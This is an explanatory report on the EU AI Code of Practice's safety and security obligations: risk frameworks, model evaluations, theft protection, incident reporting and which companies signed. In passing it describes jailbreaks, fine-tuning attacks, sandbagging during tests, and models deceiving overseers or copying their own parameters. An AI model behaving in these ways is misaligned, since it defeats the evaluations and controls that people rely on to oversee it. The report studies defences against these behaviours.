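- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards that the company would need at each level of risk;
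- a forecast of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to develop or release models, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- how the company will update the Framework.

The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies may draw on forecasts they made jointly with other providers, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast is useful because strong safeguards take time to build, so a company that expects to reach a new level within six months needs to start building them now. The AI Office can also check later how accurate the forecast was.

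The company must confirm the Framework, meaning approve it under its own procedures, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Since companies often have to notify the Commission before training ends, the four-week deadline will normally come first.

The company must review the Framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident, a near miss or the failure of a safeguard. In the review, it checks whether the Framework suits its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also record any time it did not follow the Framework, explain why, and plan how to avoid further lapses.

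### Which risks the company must identify

The company runs the full risk assessment before release. It repeats the assessment if something seriously undermines its case for release, and normally every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can reuse any parts that are still valid.

To identify risks, a signatory first lists possible risks to the interests named in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as public health and fundamental rights. The chairs' examples include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power and animal welfare. The signatory then works out which of the listed risks meet the rest of the definition for its model. It also considers how fast the harm could happen, whether anyone could reverse it, and what might cause it, such as the model's abilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use.

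It may conclude that none of the risks on this list is systemic, which is what the critics of the third draft feared. It has no such choice about the four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
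- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through deception or personalised messages.

For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the model could lead to harm, such as a small criminal gang using it to break into a hospital network. The chapter lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. These choices affect the later tests, because testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios.

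### How the company tests the model

The company gathers information from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases and expert interviews, and then evaluates the model. It can use question sets, realistic tasks, adversarial testing, or "human uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected abilities.

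Appendix 3 requires the results of pre-release evaluations to be accurate within the test, to predict how the model will behave outside it, and to be reproducible by others. For example, a company could check that the test questions were not in the training data and document how the test environment differs from real use.

Testers must also try to draw out everything the model can do, which the chapter calls elicitation. A model may fail a hacking test only because it lacked the right tools, or because its safety training made it refuse. Testers therefore adjust the prompts, give the model more computing time and better tools, or retrain it for the task. Where appropriate, they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly during a test. They must also attack the safeguards to see whether they work.

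Evaluation teams need expertise in both AI testing and the risk in question, along with enough staff, computing power and time. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This is guidance, not a fixed minimum, but a company that allows only a week should have a good explanation.

### Independent external evaluators

The company must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. They must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

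The requirement has two exceptions. A company does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model that it has already assessed or that meets other conditions, explained below. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early but could not appoint anyone suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must treat the lack of outside evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

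The exception for failed searches is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but it could reward a company for offering unattractive terms or setting unrealistic requirements. The AI Office has begun to address who counts as qualified. In July 2026, it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office's views may still change, but such a system would make it harder for a company to reject good candidates or choose friendly ones.

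After release, the company must give enough external evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and, where available, the model's written reasoning, to help with monitoring. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Comparing the risk with the criteria

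The company uses its scenarios and test results to model how harm could happen, and estimates the probability and severity of each risk. It can express the estimate as a number, a range, or a description such as "moderate" or "unlikely, with high impact".

The signatory then compares the risk with its own risk tiers, which are based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. For risks other than the four specified ones, the signatory may use other criteria if tiers would not be suitable.

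METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives examples of tiers in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The first tier for cyber offence covers a model that can solve, half the time, hacking tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. The second raises this to 40 hours. Each tier has its own safeguards, such as identity checks for users who want advanced hacking abilities. METR does not claim that these safeguards are sufficient.

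Some risks are harder to measure. METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank in the August 2025 version, although the chapter requires a measurable tier. Testers can measure how long a hacking task takes an expert, but there is no equally obvious scale for how far a model can distort public opinion.

The comparison must include a safety margin, because the model might improve after the assessment, the tests might have missed some of its abilities, and users might get around the safeguards. The company decides how large the margin should be. It must also judge whether the risks are acceptable when taken together.

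If the model's risks are acceptable, the company may proceed. If they are not, or soon might not be, it must act before it continues, for example by withholding the model, restricting access to it, or withdrawing it if it is already on the market. It must also add safeguards where needed, then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use.

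### Models that are similarly safe or safer

It would be wasteful to repeat the whole process for a smaller model that can do nothing new. A company can therefore treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm, compared with a "safe reference model".
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
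- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, such as weaker safeguards.

The company then needs no external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received the company's report on it. The company must also know the model well, which in practice rules out a competitor's closed model. A model released before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment if there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception matters less over time, because companies cannot use it for newer models that score clearly higher.

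If a reference model loses its status, for instance because of new evidence about its risks, the company has six months to find another. Otherwise, it must complete the parts of the process it skipped.

### A hypothetical model, from notification to release

Larch, the invented signatory from the earlier comparison, releases its first model with systemic risk in January 2027. The dates and results below are also invented, and the cyber tiers come from METR's example.

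| Date | What Larch does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2026 | Notifies the Commission that a planned training run will exceed 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of learning this |
| 9 October 2026 | Confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of notifying, so by 12 October |
| 16 October 2026 | Gives the AI Office an unredacted copy | Within five business days |
| 23 November to 18 December 2026 | Runs the full evaluations | Usually at least 20 business days |
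| 8 January 2027 | Confirms an updated Framework | At least two weeks before release |
| 25 January 2027 | Releases the model with restrictions | Only if the risks are acceptable |

Larch's Framework sets cyber tiers at 8 and 40 hours. It allows a model to reach the second tier only if Larch limits advanced hacking abilities to vetted users. As a safety margin, Larch multiplies its best test result by 1.5. Larch forecasts an even chance of reaching the second tier by the end of 2027.

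A quick test in November shows that the model has passed the eight-hour tier. During the full evaluations, Larch's own team finds that it solves 22-hour tasks half the time. External evaluators, using better tools, reach 30 hours. Larch multiplies this by its margin of 1.5 to get 45 hours, so it treats the model as having reached the 40-hour tier, a year earlier than it had forecast was likely. The model remains below the next tier for each of the other three specified risks.

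Larch had planned to release the model on 11 January without restrictions. It postpones the release, limits advanced hacking abilities to vetted users and starts a second round of assessment. It reuses the results for the other risks, but its testers attack the new restrictions, find a way around them and confirm that the fix works. Larch also adds a third tier at 160 hours, because it needs at least one tier that the model has not reached, and revises its forecast. It then finds the risks acceptable and releases the model on 25 January.

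On 1 March, Larch releases a smaller model that it trained separately. The smaller model scores lower on every relevant benchmark and raises no new scenarios, so Larch uses the January model as its reference and skips the external evaluation.

Later that month, Larch learns that criminals got past its vetting and used the January model to break into a company's network. Larch has to reassess the model, and it has to review its Framework now instead of waiting until January 2028. On 31 March it concludes the model's risks are no longer acceptable and restricts access further. The January model can no longer serve as a safe reference, so Larch has until 30 September to find another or fully assess the smaller model.

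### Companies set their own limits

The main weakness of this process is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. If Larch had chosen a safety margin of 1.25, the same tests on the same model would have given a result of 37.5 hours, below the second tier, and the company could have released the model on 11 January without the new restrictions. Setting the second tier at 80 hours would have had the same effect.

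Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules. Companies decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and their answers are hard to compare.

Defenders can point out that companies must at least choose their criteria in advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies set their own risk tolerance, but argues that predefined tiers stop them from adjusting it when they want to release a model. It noted that almost no company in the industry had defined acceptable risk thresholds, so even self-set limits are an improvement.

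Companies can update their Frameworks, which weakens this argument. They have to explain the change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office, which would make it hard to loosen a tier secretly, but the chapter does not forbid them to loosen one openly.

Another defence relies on the requirement that the Framework be "state of the art". The chapter's glossary defines this as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Companies must also use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, draw out their abilities and estimate risk. These requirements restrict how companies measure risk much more than how much risk they can accept, because the tiers and the safety margin need only be "appropriate".

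The AI Office could still argue that a Framework with an unusually lax tier is not state of the art. If most signatories set a tier at eight hours and one set it at 80, the office would have good reason to ask that signatory why. But comparing Frameworks would not help if all the companies loosened their limits together, which is a real danger when they compete to release models first.

Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may allow a company to release a riskier model because a competitor has released one that may be unsafe. The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories in July 2026 and insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, in the German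 trade publication Digital Magazin, adds that the office has no final method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe. These limits will be difficult to enforce until it has one.

Review by the AI Office is the strongest defence, because companies must justify their criteria to it in writing. Martino Lena objects that companies do not have to disclose their safety choices as decisions. This is only partly true of signatories, which must explain their tiers and safety margins and keep a record of key decisions for the office. Her objection is stronger when applied to disclosure to the public, which may see only a summary. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating what companies choose.

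Signatories have also agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance, so the office can define vague words more precisely without rewriting the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) similarly clarifies the rules on who manages risk within a company, by analysing the text and drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with recommendations and a checklist.

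But the quality of a review depends on the staff who carry it out. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, far more than the office's evaluation unit had when enforcement began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, so it has had little time to test companies' criteria.

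External evaluators cannot fully make up for this, because they test the model and do not decide whether the company's limit is sensible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". It calls for independent auditors to examine the whole company and set evaluation criteria themselves, instead of only confirming the company's chosen approach. Three of the people who led the drafting of the chapter, Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, co-wrote the paper, though not every author endorses every claim.

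The AI Office could reduce the problem within the existing Code by publishing reference tiers for the four specified risks. Companies could still choose different limits, but they would have to explain the difference. Tiers would be easiest to set for cyber offence, where testers can measure a model against human experts, and hardest for manipulation, where testers do not yet have a good scale.

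## What must a signatory protect, report and publish?

Under Commitments 5 to 10 of the Safety and Security chapter, published by the European Commission, a signatory must make its models hard to misuse and hard to steal, explain to the AI Office why it considers each model's risks acceptable, and report serious incidents within days. It promises the public only summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

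### Safeguards that withstand attack

Commitment 5 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chairs name jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety training, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further until it stops refusing.

The company chooses its safeguards. The chairs' examples include removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first.

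The safeguards have to suit the way the company distributes the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter every request and block a customer who abuses it. Once people can download the model, they can run it without the filter and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so the company has to rely mainly on what it did before release.

The chairs did not say how much resistance is "sufficient". The company must describe the limitations of its safeguards to the AI Office. One such limitation is that training a model on samples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour harder to spot later.

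### Protecting the model from theft

A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the filters on the company's servers. Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect the parameters until they publish or securely delete them. Each signatory sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, and these must include at least:

- **Outside attackers who do not work for a state:** a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.
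- **Insiders:** people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, such as an employee who spies for a competitor or a model that copies its own parameters out of storage.

A foreign intelligence service could bring far more people and money. The company has to plan for such a service only if it is one of the "other expected threat actors", which a leading developer would find hard to deny. The definition also counts attackers' people and money but not their AI tools, and ten professionals with capable AI agents can attempt much more than ten without them. Signatories must consider their own models' current and expected abilities when they set the goal, which is a reason to raise it over time.

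Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with measures. These are some of them:

| Objective | Measure |
|---|---|
| Know where every copy is | An internal registry of all devices and locations that store the parameters |
| Prevent theft from storage or in transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Limit who can reach the parameters | Explicit authorisation of people and software, checked at least every six months |
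| Slow down copying through software | Limits on how much data an interface can send out |
| Stop a model from copying itself | Sandboxes, meaning isolated environments in which the model runs |
| Prevent sabotage | Checks of the training data for signs of tampering |
| Notice an attack | A security team that monitors alerts from all networks and devices |

Output limits work because models are large. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. If software with access to the parameters can send out only two gigabytes a day, copying them all would take 200 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

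Companies can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. They need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, whereas safety evaluations normally require outside evaluators.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But the chairs did not explain how to compare the two models, and one that is weaker overall could still be better at biology, for example. The Act has no such exemption, so the law still requires a company to give the weaker model adequate cybersecurity if it counts as having systemic risk. As better downloadable models appear, more of a company's older models will become exempt from the commitment.

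### The Model Report

The Framework sets out how a company manages risk in general, and the Model Report shows how it did so for one model. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, including its training, its uses, the principles it should follow and its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a user starts a conversation;
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
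- the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- the safeguards and security measures, and how they meet the requirements;
- any available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any discoveries that change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient design.

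The samples let the AI Office check what a score means. If they show the model failing a hacking test because of a software bug, the low score is not evidence that the model cannot hack. The office can also ask for more samples. The company must update the report if one of the conditions in the justification comes true.

The company must give the office the report by the time it releases the model. It may remove only what national security laws require it to remove. These can include laws from outside Europe, so an American company could withhold parts of a report because of US law.

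The company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must immediately provide an interim version with the justification and the wider discoveries. Larch, the invented company that released its model on 25 January 2027, could therefore send the evaluation results as late as 15 February, three weeks after customers began using the model. Even a report delivered on time may arrive on the day of release, which leaves the office no time to study it before then.

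Serious incidents, near misses, new tools for the model and better testing methods can all require an update if they materially undermine the justification. If the company's own change to the model does so, the company must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also provide an update every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer", has not changed, or will be replaced by a more capable one within a month. The company must send each update to the office within five business days of approving it.

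### Who is responsible inside the company

Under Commitment 8, signatories must assign four responsibilities. They can choose their own structure, but a signatory that adopts the arrangement below, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to fulfil this part of the Code. This presumption is separate from the legal presumption of conformity under harmonised standards.

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
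|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for that work, such as a chief risk officer |
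| Assurance | Tell the board whether the system is adequate | The head of internal audit, for example, with outside help as appropriate |

This arrangement separates the people who want to launch a product from those who check whether it is safe. But the chief risk officer gets no veto over a release, and may answer to the same chief executive as the head of research. The board must make sure all these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

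### Staff who report concerns

Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The chairs give examples of signs of one, such as telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, or finding in anonymous surveys that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Another is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and a hostile work environment.

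CSET describes this as a commitment not to retaliate, which overstates it, because the chairs list it only as an indicator of a healthy risk culture. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive gives firmer protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. The chairs' wording is broader in one respect, because a healthy risk culture should also protect an engineer who worries about a dangerous model when the company has broken no law.

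In their statement on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs called the existing legal protections limited. They asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, with anonymous communication and the same rights as national channels, such as deadlines for a response. The Commission has since launched a Whistleblower Tool that lets tech workers confidentially report illegal conduct, according to Fortune (2026), but the tool cannot by itself create the legal rights the chairs wanted.

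### Reporting serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

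The order probably reflects urgency more than severity, since a breach can spread while the company investigates. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must also report if it suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood", so it cannot wait for proof.

Signatories must monitor sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, because a company that never looked for incidents would rarely become aware of any. They must also tell users and companies that build on the model how to report incidents.

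Suppose that Alder, another invented signatory, learns on 1 March that criminals used its model to break into a logistics company's network. These are the latest dates on which it can report:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Alder learns of its model's involvement |
| 6 March | First report, within five days |
| 3 April | First update, within four weeks |
| 1 May | Second update, within another four weeks |
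| 20 May | Alder resolves the incident, so it owes no third update |
| 19 July | Final report, within 60 days |

If Alder sent its first report on 4 March, the updates would be due by 1 April and 29 April. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a city's water supply, the first report would be due by 3 March.

Alder's first report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It must also state Alder's response and its recommendations to the authorities. Alder can explain the root cause in a later report, including the inputs and outputs that led to the breach and any safeguards that failed. Alder must also report related patterns, such as earlier near misses, and keep its records for at least five years.

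Alder itself decides when the incident is resolved, that is, when it has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the risks. Alder could end the four-weekly updates by declaring the incident resolved early, but it would then have to send the final report sooner.

Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission published a template for the reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last. Companies submit incident reports, Frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND, the Commission's secure platform.

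It is less clear which events count as serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving an AI system, and its list of harms does not mention cybersecurity breaches as such. The chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a signatory could argue that a breach that caused no serious harm was not a serious incident, even though it had agreed to a deadline for reporting breaches. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not settle this, because it covers high-risk systems and not the duty for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's hacking incident of July 2026 was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

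Companies do not have to report a near miss by itself. The AI Office may learn of one only when the company updates its Model Report, or when a similar failure later causes harm.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | In full | Summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | In full, except where national security law requires removals | Summary, if necessary |
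| Serious incident reports | Yes, as may national authorities | No promise to publish |
| Detailed records of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards | On request, for at least ten years after release | No promise to publish |
| Key decisions in managing risk | On request | No promise to publish |

Under Commitment 10, signatories publish the summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. A signatory does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

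CSET criticises the proviso for greatly reducing public scrutiny. The text does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. The company has an interest in deciding against publication when a summary would embarrass it. It does not have to announce its decision or reasons, although the AI Office could ask about them.

A legal argument for the proviso is that Articles 53 and 55 require companies to publish only the summary of training content, so a code that explains existing duties has little basis for adding a general duty to publish. Publishing some details would also help attackers, but allowing companies to remove sensitive parts already deals with that.

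The wording can also be read more strictly. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and publication often serves that purpose. If a new model is much better at finding flaws in software, hospitals and banks need to know so that they can repair their systems. Outside researchers may also notice that a test was too easy, which a small team at the AI Office could miss.

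A company could reply that "necessary" means more than "useful", and that the AI Office can assess the risk from the full report. That reply is reasonable for the details of a single evaluation, but much weaker for the basic facts about a model's dangers and safeguards, because the people who have to defend themselves against misuse never see the full report. The office could settle much of the disagreement by issuing guidance on when it considers a summary necessary.

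## Who signed, who refused, and have signatories kept their promises?

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta had refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer had joined. Outsiders cannot check most of the signatories' promises, because the companies must give most of the evidence to the AI Office, not the public. The public evidence suggests that the Code largely described what the leading companies already did, and that signing did not stop some of them from loosening their published safety policies.

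### The list of signatories

The European Commission names 21 full signatories. Eight are American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. The other 13 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias. Most of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk, so only the transparency and copyright chapters affect their work.

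The list of signatories had 26 names when the Commission first published it on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews (2025), and a later version from the European Commission had 28. Eight of those 28 are no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta has since joined.

The Commission has not explained why they left the list. They may have withdrawn, which any signatory can do at any time, or the Commission may have decided that they did not belong on a list of model providers. None of them is a well-known model developer, and no large company has left, so the Code covers about as much of the market as it did in 2025.

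The gaps in that coverage are Meta and Chinese developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have taken no public position on the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety. They still have to comply with the Act if they place models on the EU market. A company can comply, at least in part, without signing. For example, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has published a summary of its training data.

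### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that Meta would not sign it. In the statement, which the law firm UGGC Avocats reproduces, he wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", and shared their concern that the rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

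Kaplan did not name any specific measure, so his complaint about scope is hard to test. It has some basis. For example, the Act does not mention the complaints procedure in the Code's copyright chapter. His point about legal uncertainty is weaker, because the Act's duties apply to Meta anyway, and by refusing the Code Meta gave up the only method of compliance that the Commission had accepted in advance.

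Meta may also have refused because it offered its main models for download at the time, although Kaplan did not mention this. A company cannot filter or monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But Mistral also releases models for download, and it signed.

In July 2026 Meta did sign the section on marking in the separate code of practice on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

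xAI gave its reasons in a post on X at the end of July 2025. It supported the safety chapter, but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. The choice is unusual because the safety chapter is by far the most demanding of the three. A company that dislikes paperwork would more naturally have refused that one. By leaving out the other two, xAI avoided promises about opt-outs and complaints from rightsholders, though not the legal duty to have a copyright policy.

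Some companies signed with reservations. Google objected that parts of the Code departed from EU copyright law, and warned that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is the best evidence against that accusation, since the Commission cannot penalise a company for declining.

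### The Signatory Taskforce

On 30 January 2026 the AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce, a forum where it and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes its rules. The AI Office chairs the Taskforce and must convene it at least once a year. Joining is voluntary, and most signatories have joined. Members can comment on draft guidance, discuss new research and hear what the AI Office expects of them. They can also invite views from outsiders. The AI Office publishes the list of members and a high-level summary of each meeting, leaving out commercial secrets.

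The Taskforce has met much more often than its rules require. It held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, and the AI Office published a summary on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin. The members discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses covered earlier and two practical matters.

On monitoring models after release, the AI Office explained that data on real use can feed into several steps of the risk assessment and complement the tests done before release. If a company found in its logs that customers were connecting its model to factory control systems, and none of its scenarios covered that use, it could add one and reassess the risk.

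The other was what companies must tell website owners about their crawlers. Signatories have to publish information about the crawlers they use and how these respond to robots.txt, and let rightsholders be notified automatically when that information changes. If a company renamed its crawler, a newspaper that had blocked the old name would know to block the new one.

These discussions matter because much of the Code depends on how words such as "appropriate" are interpreted. Signatories of the safety chapter have agreed to interpret it in line with the AI Office's guidance, so a company that joins the Taskforce can influence the rules that it and others must follow. Meta, authors, publishers and civil society groups have no seat. They can read the summaries, but these are too general to show which company argued for what.

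### How good are the companies' safety frameworks?

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies pledged to explain how they would manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI, scores the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published since the summit. It provides the most detailed evidence on the safety promises.

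The study scores frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Scores for each criterion range from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100% (the framework fulfils it to the highest standard). A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

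Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any of the four areas. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The difficulty of the subject therefore cannot fully explain the low scores, although the study acknowledges that AI companies have had much less time to develop such practices than airlines have.

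The Future of Life Institute graded the same kind of document in July 2026, as one of six parts of its index. Seven outside experts gave grades from A to F, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table shows both results alongside each company's position on the Code.

| Company | Signed the Code? | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B− |
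| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | No | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | No | 21% | C− |
| Google | Yes | 20% | C |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | No | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | No | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | No | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework to score | F |
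| Alibaba, Z.ai | No | No framework to score | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework to score | F |

In the SaferAI study, the seven companies that signed the safety chapter average 21%, and the five non-signatories average 16%. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the signatories also average 16%. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the versions of these two companies' safety frameworks that SaferAI scored date from May and April 2025 respectively, before the chairs finished the Code.

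Neither study tests whether companies comply with the Code. Stelling and colleagues note that some of their criteria resemble the Code's provisions, but leave a version designed to match it for future work. They scored only what companies had written, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than one that ignores its own ambitious document. They also recorded whether a framework contained a commitment without judging the commitment's quality. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for stronger action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out.

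The SaferAI study still shows a gap between what signatories publish and what they have promised the AI Office. The safety chapter requires open-ended testing for unexpected abilities, but almost every framework scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. The chapter also protects external evaluators from interference, but none of the 12 frameworks contained a commitment to let outsiders write their reports without suppression. Only Google's framework covered all four risk areas the study recommends, which closely resemble the four that signatories must always assess.

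This does not prove that signatories have broken the Code, because a company can publish one policy and give the AI Office a fuller Framework. Anthropic's best-known safety policy is not its only one, since it published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025.

### What companies have published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had public safety frameworks in December 2025, the same 12 that SaferAI scored. Seven of them signed the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the remaining signatories are unlikely to need a Framework, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

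Mistral signed the whole Code and the Seoul pledge, which commits companies to publish a framework, but it had published none when the Future of Life Institute compiled its index. Mistral ranked last overall in the index and told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. It argued that because its models are open-weight, the businesses that use them can build in the safety controls they need.

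That answer explains why Mistral relies less on central safeguards, but a company that releases open models can still publish its policy. Leaving it unpublished breaks the Seoul pledge, though it may not break the Code. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office their full Framework, but they have to publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

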